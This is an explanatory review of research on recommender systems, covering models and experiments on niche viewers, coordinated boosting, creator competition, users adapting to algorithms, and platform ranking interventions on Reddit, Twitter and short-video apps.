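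The platform in this model uses collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from those of others. Viewers' tastes can be represented as a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each item, where each cell holds the strength of that viewer's interest in that item. No platform can fill in the whole table, so it assumes that a few broad patterns explain most of it and treats the weaker patterns as zero. This is called low-rank estimation, and the weight of each pattern is its singular value. In the model, the platform drops every pattern whose weight is at or below a limit, which represents how much exploration the platform can do.

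Suppose 100 viewers like only a popular item and 9 like only a niche one, each with an interest of 1. The weight of each pattern is then the square root of its number of fans, which gives 10 and 3. If the limit is 4, the platform drops the niche pattern and estimates that the nine have no interest in anything. It breaks the tie by popularity and shows them the popular item, which they value at zero, while the majority gets perfect recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the limit lies between the weights of the two patterns. They add that in a related model with a table of 100 cells, as few as two missing cells can be enough to lose the minority's tastes.

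In the next case, some majority users boost the niche item by engaging with it as if they had some interest in it. The table gives the weight of the weaker pattern, calculated from the model.

| Majority viewers who boost | Interest each pretends to have | Weight of the weaker pattern | What the nine fans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.00 | The popular item |
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.77 | The popular item |
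| 50 | 0.6 | 4.03 | The niche item |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.55 | The popular item |

Fifty people boosting at 0.5 accomplish nothing, but at 0.6 they succeed. Surprisingly, when the whole majority boosts (last row), the nine fans become harder to detect than before, because the niche item looks like a second favourite of the same crowd and a single pattern explains almost all the data. The paper's conditions allow for this, because the boosters' combined liking for popular items counts against them. Boosters must also show less interest in the niche item than they have in their own favourite, or the system will start recommending the niche item to them. If the conditions hold, the targeted fans gain and nobody loses, though minority viewers who like other niche items still get recommendations they don't want.

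In the model, the platform gains from this, though the people who do it usually see it as a protest against the platform. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, boosting makes them more accurate. If it wants engagement, the boosting itself counts, and fifty boosters at 0.6 raise the total from 109 to 139. But that formula counts all engagement whether or not the boost works, so the failed campaign of 100 raises the total even more, to 169. It also treats boosting as extra time on the platform, but people who boost a post instead of watching something else might add nothing.

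To apply the formula, campaigners would need figures such as the platform's limit and the weights of the majority's tastes, most of which outsiders can only guess. The paper provides a procedure that finds a workable boost from these figures and tolerates modest errors in them. The main results also assume that the two groups have no tastes in common. An appendix relaxes this assumption but gives no procedure for finding the right boost.

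#### The Goodreads simulation and the survey

To test whether boosting works outside these assumptions, Fedorova and colleagues used records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction to pick which two of four new books a reader would add to their shelf. In a test on 21,310 other readers, the model picked at least one book correctly 98.8% of the time. It did so mainly by favouring popular books, and it often failed for readers with less common tastes.

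The researchers then picked ten rarely recommended authors and altered the training data to simulate a campaign. In it, 80% of the readers of the most popular books added one of the ten authors' new books to their shelves, along with an older book by one, three or seven of them. The model was tested on 149 cases in which a test reader really had shelved the targeted book and the alternatives were by popular authors. It recommended the targeted book in 47 of these cases before the change, 145 after the lightest campaign and 142 after the heaviest. Its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

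The effect is large, but the campaign enlisted four-fifths of the mainstream audience, which hardly any real campaign could do. The researchers trained too few models to find out how small a group would be enough. They expect a smaller group to work, and the size of the effect makes that plausible. Each author's result is also based on only 10 to 26 readers.

The same paper reports a May 2025 survey of 100 American users of recommendation platforms about their own habits. Thirty-two had tried to influence other people's feeds, 20 by engaging with something on purpose and 20 by holding back, including 8 who did both. Of the 20 who engaged, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or supported. Those who held back were more likely to want to keep harmful or political posts from spreading. Sixty-eight of the 100 had engaged with something to influence their own feed. The sample was small and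 recruited online, and the answers were self-reported, so the survey shows that trying to influence other people's feeds is not rare among such users, but not how common it is in general.

### Creators who compete for attention

The models so far take the supply of posts as given. In Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, creators choose what to make while viewers' tastes stay fixed. Each creator divides their content among a number of features, and each viewer gives every feature a weight. The match between a creator and a viewer is the sum of the products of the two. A better match brings the creator a higher chance of appearing in the viewer's feed, and more engagement once there. So if a creator's match is *m* and the rivals' matches add up to *r*, the payoff from that viewer under the simpler of the paper's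 two main ranking rules is:

*m* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The match counts twice, so the payoff rises faster and faster as the match improves. An excellent match with a few viewers earns more than a fair match with many. The table shows what one creator earns when there are two creators and two viewers. One viewer weights cooking at 0.9 and football at 0.1, and the other does the reverse.

| This creator makes | Rival makes cooking | Rival makes half and half | Rival makes football |
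|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Half and half | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Football | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Some single-topic choice beats the mixture whatever the rival does, and both creators do best when they take different topics. Acharya and colleagues prove more generally that if an equilibrium exists, every creator in it puts everything into one feature. Whether creators choose different features depends on how strictly the system picks the best match. In simulations with synthetic data and with records from MovieLens, Amazon Music and the clothing-rental service Rent the Runway, strict ranking led creators to specialise in different things, while more randomness made their content more alike. When chance largely decides whose content appears, a creator has little reason to avoid a crowded topic and may as well make whatever most viewers like.

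Both viewers and creators did worse as randomness rose. This is weak evidence against exploration, because the platform in this model already has full information about everyone's tastes, so showing people something unexpected reveals nothing new. In the model of niche fans above, too little exploration caused the harm.

The features are directions that an algorithm extracts from past ratings, and they need not match genres. One feature might combine length, tone and subject, so counting the creators who stick to one topic would be a poor test of the theorem. In an earlier model, from *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), creators can keep some profit where they specialise, but competition drives their profit to zero where they all make the same kind of content. Neither model has viewers whose tastes respond to what creators make. Acharya and colleagues mention a model by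 other researchers in which both viewers and creators change, but its creators follow a fixed rule and do not plan.

#### Attention as wages

Platforms reward most creators mainly with attention. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, study how an advertising-funded platform would distribute that attention. In their model, creators differ in ability, and the quality of a post is its creator's ability times effort. Creators make an effort only if an audience rewards it. Looking at any post or advertisement is a burden to viewers, who benefit only from good posts on their favourite topic. The more their enjoyment exceeds that burden, the more advertising the platform can show before they leave.

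Showing a post to one more viewer has two effects. The viewer gets some enjoyment from the post but has to give it attention. The creator also gains a larger audience, which leads them to put in more effort and improves the post for everyone else who sees it. The platform shows the post if the combined effect is positive, even if that viewer would rather not see it. Chen and colleagues call such recommendations attention subsidies.

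Suppose a topic has 50 keen viewers, who value quality at 1, and 50 lukewarm ones, who value it at 0.4. Looking at a post costs 0.5. A creator's effort is a tenth of the square root of their audience. If a creator of ability 1 reaches only the keen viewers, quality is 0.71 and the total surplus is about 10. If the post also goes to the lukewarm viewers, quality rises to 1. The lukewarm viewers each lose 0.1, the keen ones each gain 0.5, and the surplus is 20. The platform shows it to everyone, provided that the rest of the feed keeps the lukewarm viewers from leaving. Repeating the calculation for other abilities gives this:

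| Creator's ability | Best audience for the platform | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | Nobody |
| 0.71 | 50 | Keen viewers |
| 1 | 100 | Keen and lukewarm viewers |
| 2 | 196 | All of those, and 96 people with no interest in the topic |

A creator's audience jumps from zero to fifty as their ability rises from 0.70 to 0.71. Chen and colleagues call this the attention cliff. It arises because audience and effort depend on each other: a creator with few viewers makes little effort, and the resulting post isn't good enough to show even to those few. Two creators of nearly equal ability can therefore have very different reach without any mistake or bias in the ranking. The threshold is higher for small topics. Halving the number of viewers of each kind raises the ability a creator needs to be shown at all from 0.71 to 1. If nobody in a niche reaches the threshold, the topic vanishes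 from the platform, and this happens sooner if the platform has to estimate people's abilities and tastes.

This argument depends on viewers being unable to tell whether a post is worth their time without spending the time. That is roughly true for a photo or a short text, but Chen and colleagues admit that it fits longer videos less well. The platform in the model also observes the quality of every post and fixes its rule in advance. It does not learn from behaviour as platforms do in the retraining models, and viewers cannot steer it.

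When the platform can also pay money, the model often divides creators by ability. Those below a threshold get only exposure. Above it, exposure stays constant and any further reward comes in cash, because the extra viewers would be people who don't want the post. When viewers' attention becomes more valuable to advertisers, the platform pays its best creators in cash and shows viewers fewer posts outside their interests. Chen and colleagues point out that TikTok and YouTube combine exposure with payment programmes in a similar way. That fits the model, but a platform that only wanted to keep its stars from moving to a competitor would do the same. Checking whether irrelevant recommendations become rarer when advertising prices rise would be a better test.

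## Experiments on viewers and on the feed's response to them

The models of strategic viewers assume that people act differently depending on what they believe about the algorithm. This is hard to check on a real platform, because if someone starts skipping more videos, the platform shows them different videos, and those may cause the next change in their behaviour. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that played songs at random, whatever its listeners did, so the only thing that varied was what people believed about it.

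### Listeners who adapt to a description

The analysis covered 657 of the 750 people recruited online, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved in very unusual ways. Each person listened to songs from a pool of 196 hits in two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip, restart or jump ahead in each song.

Half of the participants read at the start that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new artists to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what people in general like. Only the first group had recommendations to influence, but naive listeners respond only to the song that is playing, so they should have behaved the same way in both groups.

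Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told the rest nothing new.

In the second session, people told about likes pressed "like" or "dislike" on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people told about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The table shows the average differences per person.

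| Group | Compared with | Songs liked or disliked | Songs skipped within 5 seconds | Other clicks (pause, back, jump ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that likes count more | Told nothing new | +2.9 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Told that listening time counts more | Told nothing new | −3.0 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Expecting recommendations | Not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

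People who were told nothing new fell in the middle, which suggests that they already assumed likes had some effect, presumably from using Spotify and similar services.

The evidence on listening time is weaker. Someone who thinks the algorithm uses listening time might play favourites for longer and cut other songs short, which would make their listening times more uneven. Listening times did become slightly more uneven among people told that time mattered, and slightly less so among people told about likes, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Expecting recommendations had a clearer effect. People who expected them moved through the songs faster and gave more feedback. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were giving up some enjoyment to train the algorithm.

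This matters for short-video feeds, which depend heavily on seconds watched. The experiment shows that people readily change how they use buttons when they hear that buttons matter, but not that they can, or do, manage their watching time as carefully.

#### Were they just trying to please?

Participants might press "like" more often simply because the researchers had mentioned likes. Cen and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that participants who expected recommendations also clicked pause and back more often than those who did not expect them. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, and it did not suggest that the player recorded those clicks.

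They also point out that people told about listening time used fewer likes, although their instructions never mentioned likes. This is less convincing, because someone eager to please could hear that time now counts for more and conclude that likes count for less. Cen and colleagues make the same argument from the listening times of people told about likes, but the change in those times was not statistically significant in their results.

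Their remaining argument is that age groups reacted differently, which they would not expect if participants were merely following cues. When they expected recommendations, people under 35 skipped 5.6 more songs within five seconds, and older people only 1.3 more. Older people seemed to use the other buttons more, but those differences were not significant. But there is no obvious reason why young and old people would try to please a researcher in the same way.

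Cen and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the descriptions affected people who expected recommendations and people who didn't, a result they call surprising. It fits the theory badly, because a listener who plans ahead should care how the algorithm learns only if it will later recommend something. Perhaps everyone carried over habits from other services, or perhaps people who expected recommendations fell back on likes, whatever the description. Participants may also have wanted the researchers to understand their tastes, and used whichever signal they thought the researchers would read. That would still be adapting to an algorithm, but in the model, strategization means adapting for the sake of later recommendations.

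#### What listeners said they do elsewhere

Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. The researchers also asked, in an open question, whether participants ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use outside the study or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers.

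The 47% figure is imprecise. The question gave two examples of such behaviour, and the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The individual answers are more useful than the total. During the experiment, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk, although the player was choosing songs at random. Another plays things they dislike on YouTube and walks out of the room, so that YouTube won't "pigeonhole" them. A third keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends won't affect their recommendations, and others open a private window when they only want to check something.

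People who stood to gain more seem to have tried harder. Participants who used music recommendation services more than once a week liked or disliked 4.7 more songs if they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for those who used the services less often.

The experiment shows that the groups differed on average, but not how many individuals adapted or whether adapting gets anyone better music. The researchers also told people how the algorithm worked, which platforms rarely do. Cen and colleagues suspect that adapting is more common on TikTok, where people are more aware of the algorithm, but they did not test this.

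They warn that companies testing new ranking rules by counting reactions could misread the results. If likes go up under a new rule, people may be enjoying the posts more, or they may be enjoying them less and liking the few good ones more readily to get different posts.

### Reddit readers and an article's rank

An experiment on how the feed responds to users needs a ranking that can change. In the winter of 2016–17, the communication scholar J. Nathan Matias ran such an experiment on r/worldnews, a Reddit community that then had over 14 million subscribers, and reported it in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*.

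The community's moderators listed news sites that readers often reported as inaccurate or sensational, including the Daily Mail, the Sun and the New York Post. When someone posted a link to one of these sites, Matias's software randomly assigned the discussion to one of three conditions. In the first, it did nothing. In the second, it put a message at the top of the comments asking readers to look for further evidence and link to it. In the third, the message also suggested that readers consider voting the article down.

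Matias and the moderators expected the plain request to backfire, because Reddit's ranking might count fact-checkers' extra comments as a sign of popularity and show the dubious article to more people. They thought the suggestion to vote might reduce this effect.

Comments were more likely to include links to evidence, as requested, under both messages, and Matias estimates that the request would add about 27 such comments a day across the community. Reddit altered its ranking soon after the experiment began, so he analysed only the 1,104 discussions from 7 December onwards. The software also recorded the positions of 516 of the articles among the community's top 300 posts every four minutes for seven hours.

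Matias's preregistered test, which compared the highest position each article reached, showed no clear effect of either message. He then ran an unplanned analysis that estimated the effect at each four-minute mark. It adjusted for the number of other articles in the ranking that carried a message, because when one article drops, the ones below it rise. In this analysis, the plain request lowered articles by as many as 25 positions, and the effect was largest a little over an hour after posting. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size could hide an article from most readers.

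This analysis was unplanned, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, and the drop of 25 is the largest of 105 estimates. It is also an average that counts articles outside the top 300 as zero. It could mean that every article fell 25 places, or that one in ten fell from about fiftieth place out of the top 300 while the rest stayed where they were.

The message that suggested voting had no detectable effect on rank, although only that message mentioned the ranking. The difference between the two messages' effects was no larger than chance could produce, so it may not need an explanation such as readers resenting the instruction. Both messages lowered the articles' vote scores. Reddit's published code, which was incomplete and out of date, ranked posts mainly by upvotes minus downvotes and by age, so readers most likely affected rank through their votes. Discussions with the plain request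 also had far fewer comments, an average of 12 against 61 in the untouched group, but that may be because their lower rank meant fewer people saw them.

If the published code is a fair guide, Reddit ranked articles with a fixed formula that did not learn from readers' behaviour. Fewer votes lowered an article's rank, but the effect ended when the article grew old and dropped out of the ranking. Most feeds now use people's reactions to decide what to show them later, so a change in behaviour can affect the ranking of posts that don't exist yet. Testing this requires a platform to change something briefly and measure whether the effect lasts after the change ends.

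### The sleep reminders that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under half a minute, each giving viewers a friendly reminder that it was late and they should go to bed.

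From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform's ranking added a small bonus to the score of these clips for a random 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus did not guarantee that a clip would appear, and it stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 whose ranking had not changed. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second, whose feeds could still show the clips without the bonus.

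During the campaign week, the group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the comparison group, and 2.18% more time overall. People who never opened the app during those hours showed no effect, which suggests that the bonus worked only during the intended hours. If the whole increase came from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That would be a very large effect for one short clip in a feed that delivers about 400 videos a day.

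The effects shrank after the campaign but did not disappear. The weekly estimates below use a slightly different calculation, so the first row differs a little from the figures above.

| Period | Total time on the app | Time between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| 1 week later | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 6 weeks later | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| 8 weeks later | No clear effect | +3.6% |

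The late-night effect is statistically significant in every week. The effect on total time is weaker, sometimes borderline, and indistinguishable from zero after the sixth week.

#### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues explain this with a model of a recommender system stuck on a wrong estimate of a viewer's taste. The viewer's real taste for a kind of video, here celebrity content, is a number between 0 and 1. The system estimates that number and gives this kind of video a matching share of the feed. The viewer watches more when that share is closer to their real taste.

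After each period, the system revises its estimate in light of the viewer's reactions:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (real taste − old estimate)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of evidence. Changing the feed has a downside, so the system changes it only if the new estimate is far enough from the old one. The inaction zone is the range of estimates too close to the old one to justify a change.

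Suppose the viewer's real taste for celebrity videos is 0.6, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the zone extends 0.1 either way. In an ordinary week the viewer sees few of these videos, so there is little evidence and *w* is only 0.1. The estimate moves to 0.24, which is inside the zone, and the feed stays at 0.2. If a campaign shows the viewer more of them, *w* rises to 0.4 and the estimate moves to 0.36. This is outside the zone, so the system changes the feed. The feed stays changed after the campaign ends because the new share depends on what the system learned, not on the bonus. In the model, the match between feed and taste is 1 minus the square of the gap, so it rises from 0.84 to 0.94.

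Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. In the retraining example in the previous section, a platform could discover someone's unprompted interest only by deliberately changing what it showed. Here the campaign changed the feed by accident, and the system detected an interest it had been underserving.

The model, however, covers only three periods (before, during and after the campaign), while real evidence accumulates every week. In the example, a weight of 0.1 means that the old estimate carries as much evidence as nine ordinary weeks. After four ordinary weeks, the weight would be 4/13, or about 0.31, and the estimate would reach 0.32, which is outside the zone even without a campaign. So the system stays stuck only if ordinary viewing gives almost no evidence about celebrity videos, or if the system discards evidence too weak to act on. Either is possible, but the experiment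 did not measure them. Luo and colleagues say that the zone is a simplification and that nobody can observe its width directly.

The small size of the push is another difficulty for the model. In the model, the campaign raises use at once by bringing the feed closer to the viewer's taste, but the bonus added at most one clip per person. One clip cannot improve a week's feed enough to produce 14.75% more late-night viewing. Most of the rise during the campaign must have come from what happened after the clip, either in the system or in the viewer.

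#### Did the feed change, or the viewers?

Luo and colleagues have direct evidence that the feed changed, because the platform's logs record what it recommended as well as what people watched. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9% higher in the group with the bonus than in the comparison group. The share was 2.5% higher for anime and 1.3% higher for sports, but 2.4% lower for books, 1.8% lower for cars and 1.3% lower for current affairs. These are relative changes in small shares, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. The gains were largest in the categories that the platform had been showing to keen viewers of celebrity content before the experiment, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance.

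A feed can also change because its viewer has changed. The clips might have worked as advertisements, making people keener on celebrities and related topics, with the system only following their new interests. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured the share of recommended videos that people played. It rose in almost every category, but no more in celebrity-related categories than in others. So the platform was recommending more of what celebrity fans like, while viewers had become more willing to watch recommended videos in general. The researchers conclude that the system had also become better at picking individual videos within each category.

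They add that time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, didn't change. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, people would probably have watched more live broadcasts too.

This is reasonable evidence against advertising, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the reminders started a habit of staying up. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, and people may want different things at 3 a.m. than at noon. If treated users used the app more at night, their daily totals would include more of the night-time feed, and the share of games and anime could rise without the system having learned anything new about anyone. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed across 38 categories. That argument addresses whether people watched more of the same,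 but not whether they watched at a different hour. The late-night effect also lasted longer than the effect on total time, as a new habit of staying up would predict.

Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games or anime. This fits the learning explanation poorly, because celebrity entertainment is the taste the system is supposed to have discovered. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system should be least certain about them. The estimated change was largest in that group, at 1.7%, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so this test is inconclusive.

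One small effect went in the opposite direction from the main result. Among people who hadn't used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, those eligible for the bonus used it about 2% less during those hours than the comparison group. The difference is only borderline significant, but the reminders may have worked on people who didn't already stay up.

The comparison group may also have been affected, because the platform trains its models on everyone's reactions, and what it learned from the treated users could have changed other people's feeds. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the two groups more alike, and that their estimates are therefore too low, if anything. The spillover was probably small, since a tenth of users were in the campaign, with one boosted clip each.

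The experiment shows that a brief, random change to a ranking can alter both use and recommendations for weeks, but not how much of that effect came from the system's learning. To measure this, the platform would have had to give the bonus to two random groups and keep one group's reactions out of its training data. The system's learning would be the cause if late-night use stayed high only in the group whose reactions it had learned from, and the viewers would be the cause if use stayed high in both groups.

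Higher use also doesn't show that the feed suited people better in a way they would endorse. The model is built on the assumption that people watch more when the feed matches their taste, so extra hours at 3 a.m. count as evidence of a better match. The platform ran the campaign because it suspected that those hours were not a sign of a better match.

### Reordering a feed from outside

Few researchers have a platform willing to change its ranking for them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw in their feeds without the platforms' cooperation. They recruited desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X to install a browser extension. When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension sent the platform's first batch of posts to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts in about half a second, and in some versions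 added or replaced posts, before the participant saw anything.

The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election and included 9,386 people. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to the platform's ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity.
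- One replaced political posts with posts that cut against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with posts that a language model judged valuable to both sides.
- One added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

This intervention was far heavier than the sleep reminders. The two versions that only reordered posts moved each post by an average of about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

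The effects on viewers were small. Across the five versions, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues note that if X's ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, any change to it should have reduced that time. But at least in the code X has since published, the ranking adds up predicted reactions, not minutes, so there was room for people to stay longer.

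An extension suits some questions better than a platform's own experiment. The researchers chose the rankings without needing a company's approval, and they could run the same ones on three competing services at once. Six months also gave viewers time to get used to the new order. Stray and colleagues think they probably measured the settled effect and not a first reaction, citing earlier research in which people took about three months to adjust to a change in a platform. If so, the result covers much of the viewers' half of the loop.

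The experiment provides much less evidence about how the platforms responded to users. The extension changed the feed after the platform had ranked it, while Facebook, Reddit and X kept running their own systems on participants' behaviour. If someone in the reordering group started liking the calmer posts at the top of the page, the platform may have sent more of them, giving the extension more to move up. If the same person scrolled past them instead, the platform may have sent fewer, leaving the extension little to move up. Either way, the platform's response became part of the six-month result, and the totals for time and attitudes can't show how large that response was or which way it went.

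The extension's reordering could also distort the platform's estimate of a participant's taste. Ranking systems discount likes for posts near the top. If the system uses the order in which the platform sent the posts, it will count a like for the fifteenth post as strong evidence of taste, even though the extension had put that post first. Whether this happened depends on how each site records positions, which outsiders can't easily find out.

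The extension worked only on desktop computers and reordered only the first batch of posts, while most people do most of their scrolling on phones. The platforms therefore collected data on each participant from both altered and unaltered feeds, which probably diluted any response to the altered part.

Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate what would happen if a platform gave everyone one of these rankings. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for a general audience, the lead researcher predicts that the effects would be larger, because the change would also reach phones, people who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and journalists and politicians might write differently if a different kind of post did well.

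These are reasonable predictions, but the experiment did not test them. It involved fewer than ten thousand people across three enormous networks, too few to give a politician any reason to change tone. The summary also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". That holds only if nothing else in the loop adapts to counteract the change. Creators might learn to produce posts that a classifier scores as compassionate but that still make people angry at the other party, and a system trained on engagement would tend to favour those posts.

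The sleep-reminder experiment gives better evidence about learning because the platform kept recording after it switched the bonus off. Stray and colleagues compared people under an altered ranking with people under the ordinary one, but their experiment had no later period with the extension off and the platform's own ranking restored. If feeds had still differed in such a period, that would suggest the platform had learned something from the altered ranking.

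The extension could provide a more direct measure even without a period like that, because it received every batch of posts before any reordering, in all groups, including the one with ordinary ranking. Comparing the original batches that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to each group, month by month, would show whether the platforms had begun to choose different posts for people whose feeds the extension was rearranging.

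## How extra visibility changes what creators post

The experiments above changed what viewers saw or believed about a feed. Effects on creators are harder to study because creators with the most views tend to post the most, but the views may not be the reason. Frequent posters have more posts for people to see, a big news event can raise both posting and views in the same week, and someone who is getting better at making videos may make more of them and also attract more views. A platform can isolate the effect of views by giving randomly chosen people extra visibility and then counting what they post.

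### Twitter's sixteenfold boost

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment that Twitter ran in September 2021 on 4.9 million people who tweeted at least once during a two-week period. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets using a score for the chance that a viewer would like, retweet or reply to them. For a random third of these people, Twitter multiplied the score of every tweet they posted by 16. Most scores are so low that this might lift a tweet from 300th place in someone's feed to 100th, but not to the top.

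Over the following two weeks, the people who had received the boost spent about six minutes (1%) more on Twitter than the others, who averaged 589 minutes. They also wrote 1.7% more tweets and liked 1.7% more tweets by other people.

These figures don't show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone, because a boost helps one author only by pushing others down. Suppose a viewer's feed has two candidate tweets, with scores of 0.03 and 0.01. Multiplying the second score by 16 gives 0.16, which moves that tweet to the top. Multiplying both gives 0.48 and 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged. The experiment boosted about 0.8% of active users, so each of the others lost very little. If more accounts had been boosted, each boosted account would have gained less.

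The researchers therefore tried to estimate the effect of one extra reaction on the person who receives it, which doesn't depend on how many people get a boost. Twitter could not add likes without faking them, so it randomly changed people's chances of getting them. Statisticians call this kind of random change an instrument. The boost shows tweets to more viewers, who leave more reactions, which may lead the author to use Twitter more. Boosted accounts received an average of 724 reactions during the experiment and the others 269, a difference of about 456. Dividing the six extra minutes by 456 gives about 0.8 seconds of extra use per reaction.

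This division works only if the boost affects people solely through reactions. The people in the experiment didn't know about the boost, and in 2021 Twitter did not show authors how many people had seen a tweet, so they could not respond to the views themselves. They could, however, have responded to gaining followers. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic evidence that this distorted the result, but they say they cannot rule it out.

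#### Eight seconds or less than one

The simple division also assumes that a reaction affects everyone equally. To avoid that assumption, the researchers used a machine-learning method that estimates the effect separately for different kinds of user, based on traits such as past activity, followers and country. By this estimate, one extra reaction added 8.4 seconds of use over the next two weeks for the average person and more than 2.12 minutes for the top 1%. Most users barely changed their use, and for at least a quarter of them the estimated effect was below zero.

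The average of 8.4 seconds per extra reaction is about ten times the simple figure of 0.8 seconds. If it applied evenly to all 456 extra reactions, boosted people would have spent an extra 64 minutes on Twitter, but they spent only six. Both estimates can be right only if most of the extra reactions went to people who hardly care about one more. That is probably what happened, because the median user received eight reactions during the experiment with or without the boost, so a minority of popular accounts must have collected nearly all the extra ones. The 0.8-second figure mostly reflects these accounts, which gained hundreds or thousands of reactions, while the 8.4-second average counts every user equally. The equal medians also mean that the boost did very little for a typical user, who had little to respond to.

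Mummalaneni and colleagues describe the most responsive 1% as people with older accounts and more followers who use Twitter less regularly. But Mexican accounts may make up much of that group. They were about 3% of the sample, and the model adds 1.94 minutes to the estimate for an account in Mexico, while no other country adds as much as 0.2. The researchers' comparison of the top 1% with everyone else leaves out country. There is no obvious reason why Mexicans should value a like so much more than Brazilians do, and chance or a local event in those weeks could have produced the difference.

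The researchers calculate that one extra reaction for each person in the top 1% would add about 115,000 minutes of use, compared with 30,000 if the reactions went to the most active 1%. But this calculation relies on the same estimates used to select the top 1%, and the highest estimates are likely to contain the largest errors. A second experiment that boosted only these people would show how much of the gain is real.

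They also found that a person who receives one extra reaction gives about 0.1 extra reactions to others. Under the formula used earlier for the cooking videos, *d* / (1 − *g*), one reaction becomes about 1.1 when *g* is 0.1. The researchers call this a "virtuous cycle" but conclude that it is small.

### Small creators against established ones

Most Twitter users in the experiment had few followers, but it wasn't designed to study small accounts. A large Asian short-video platform ran an experiment specifically on small creators, defined as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of its creators. For two weeks in March 2022, the platform gave extra weight in its ranking to videos by a random half of about 960,000 small creators.

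Hu, Huang and Zhang report in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* that creators who received 265.65% more exposure than others posted 5.87% more videos, or roughly 0.02% more videos for each 1% of extra exposure. This ratio is crude because it assumes that every extra view has the same effect. If the first few extra viewers matter most, a much smaller boost might have produced nearly all of the increase.

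The extra videos did not seem worse. Viewers who watched for more than a moment were as likely to like or comment as before, and the average video was no shorter. This comparison covers only the 19% of creators who posted anything during the experiment.

Creators also replied to comments on their own videos 37% more often per video, which Hu and colleagues count as greater effort. But if exposure more than tripled and viewers commented at the same rate, creators had many more comments to answer and may well have answered a smaller share of them.

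The boosted creators gained 290% more new followers than the comparison group, which would matter after the boost ended. But this percentage is uncertain because the comparison group's average gain is hard to distinguish from zero. One account in the experiment gained almost 70,000 times as many followers as the average.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the boost works better for small creators who are already relatively popular. These creators were about 1% of the sample and had 79% of its views. On average, they added about seven times as many videos as the less popular creators, but they were already posting about 13 times as many. By the paper's figures, their output therefore rose by roughly 3%, compared with roughly 6% for the less popular creators. A platform would get more videos per boosted account by choosing the popular creators, but the percentages suggest that visibility motivates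 the others more.

#### What viewers lose

In December 2022 the same platform tested how much viewers value small creators. It removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool of candidates for 4.5 million viewers and left the pool unchanged for 9 million others. Over 11 days, the first group spent 0.33% more time watching than the second. Viewers played at least 90% of the video in 16% of views of small creators' videos, compared with 36% for other creators' videos.

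So extra visibility leads small creators to make more content that viewers, on average, watch for less time. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether some of those creators later improved enough to make up for the lost watch time.

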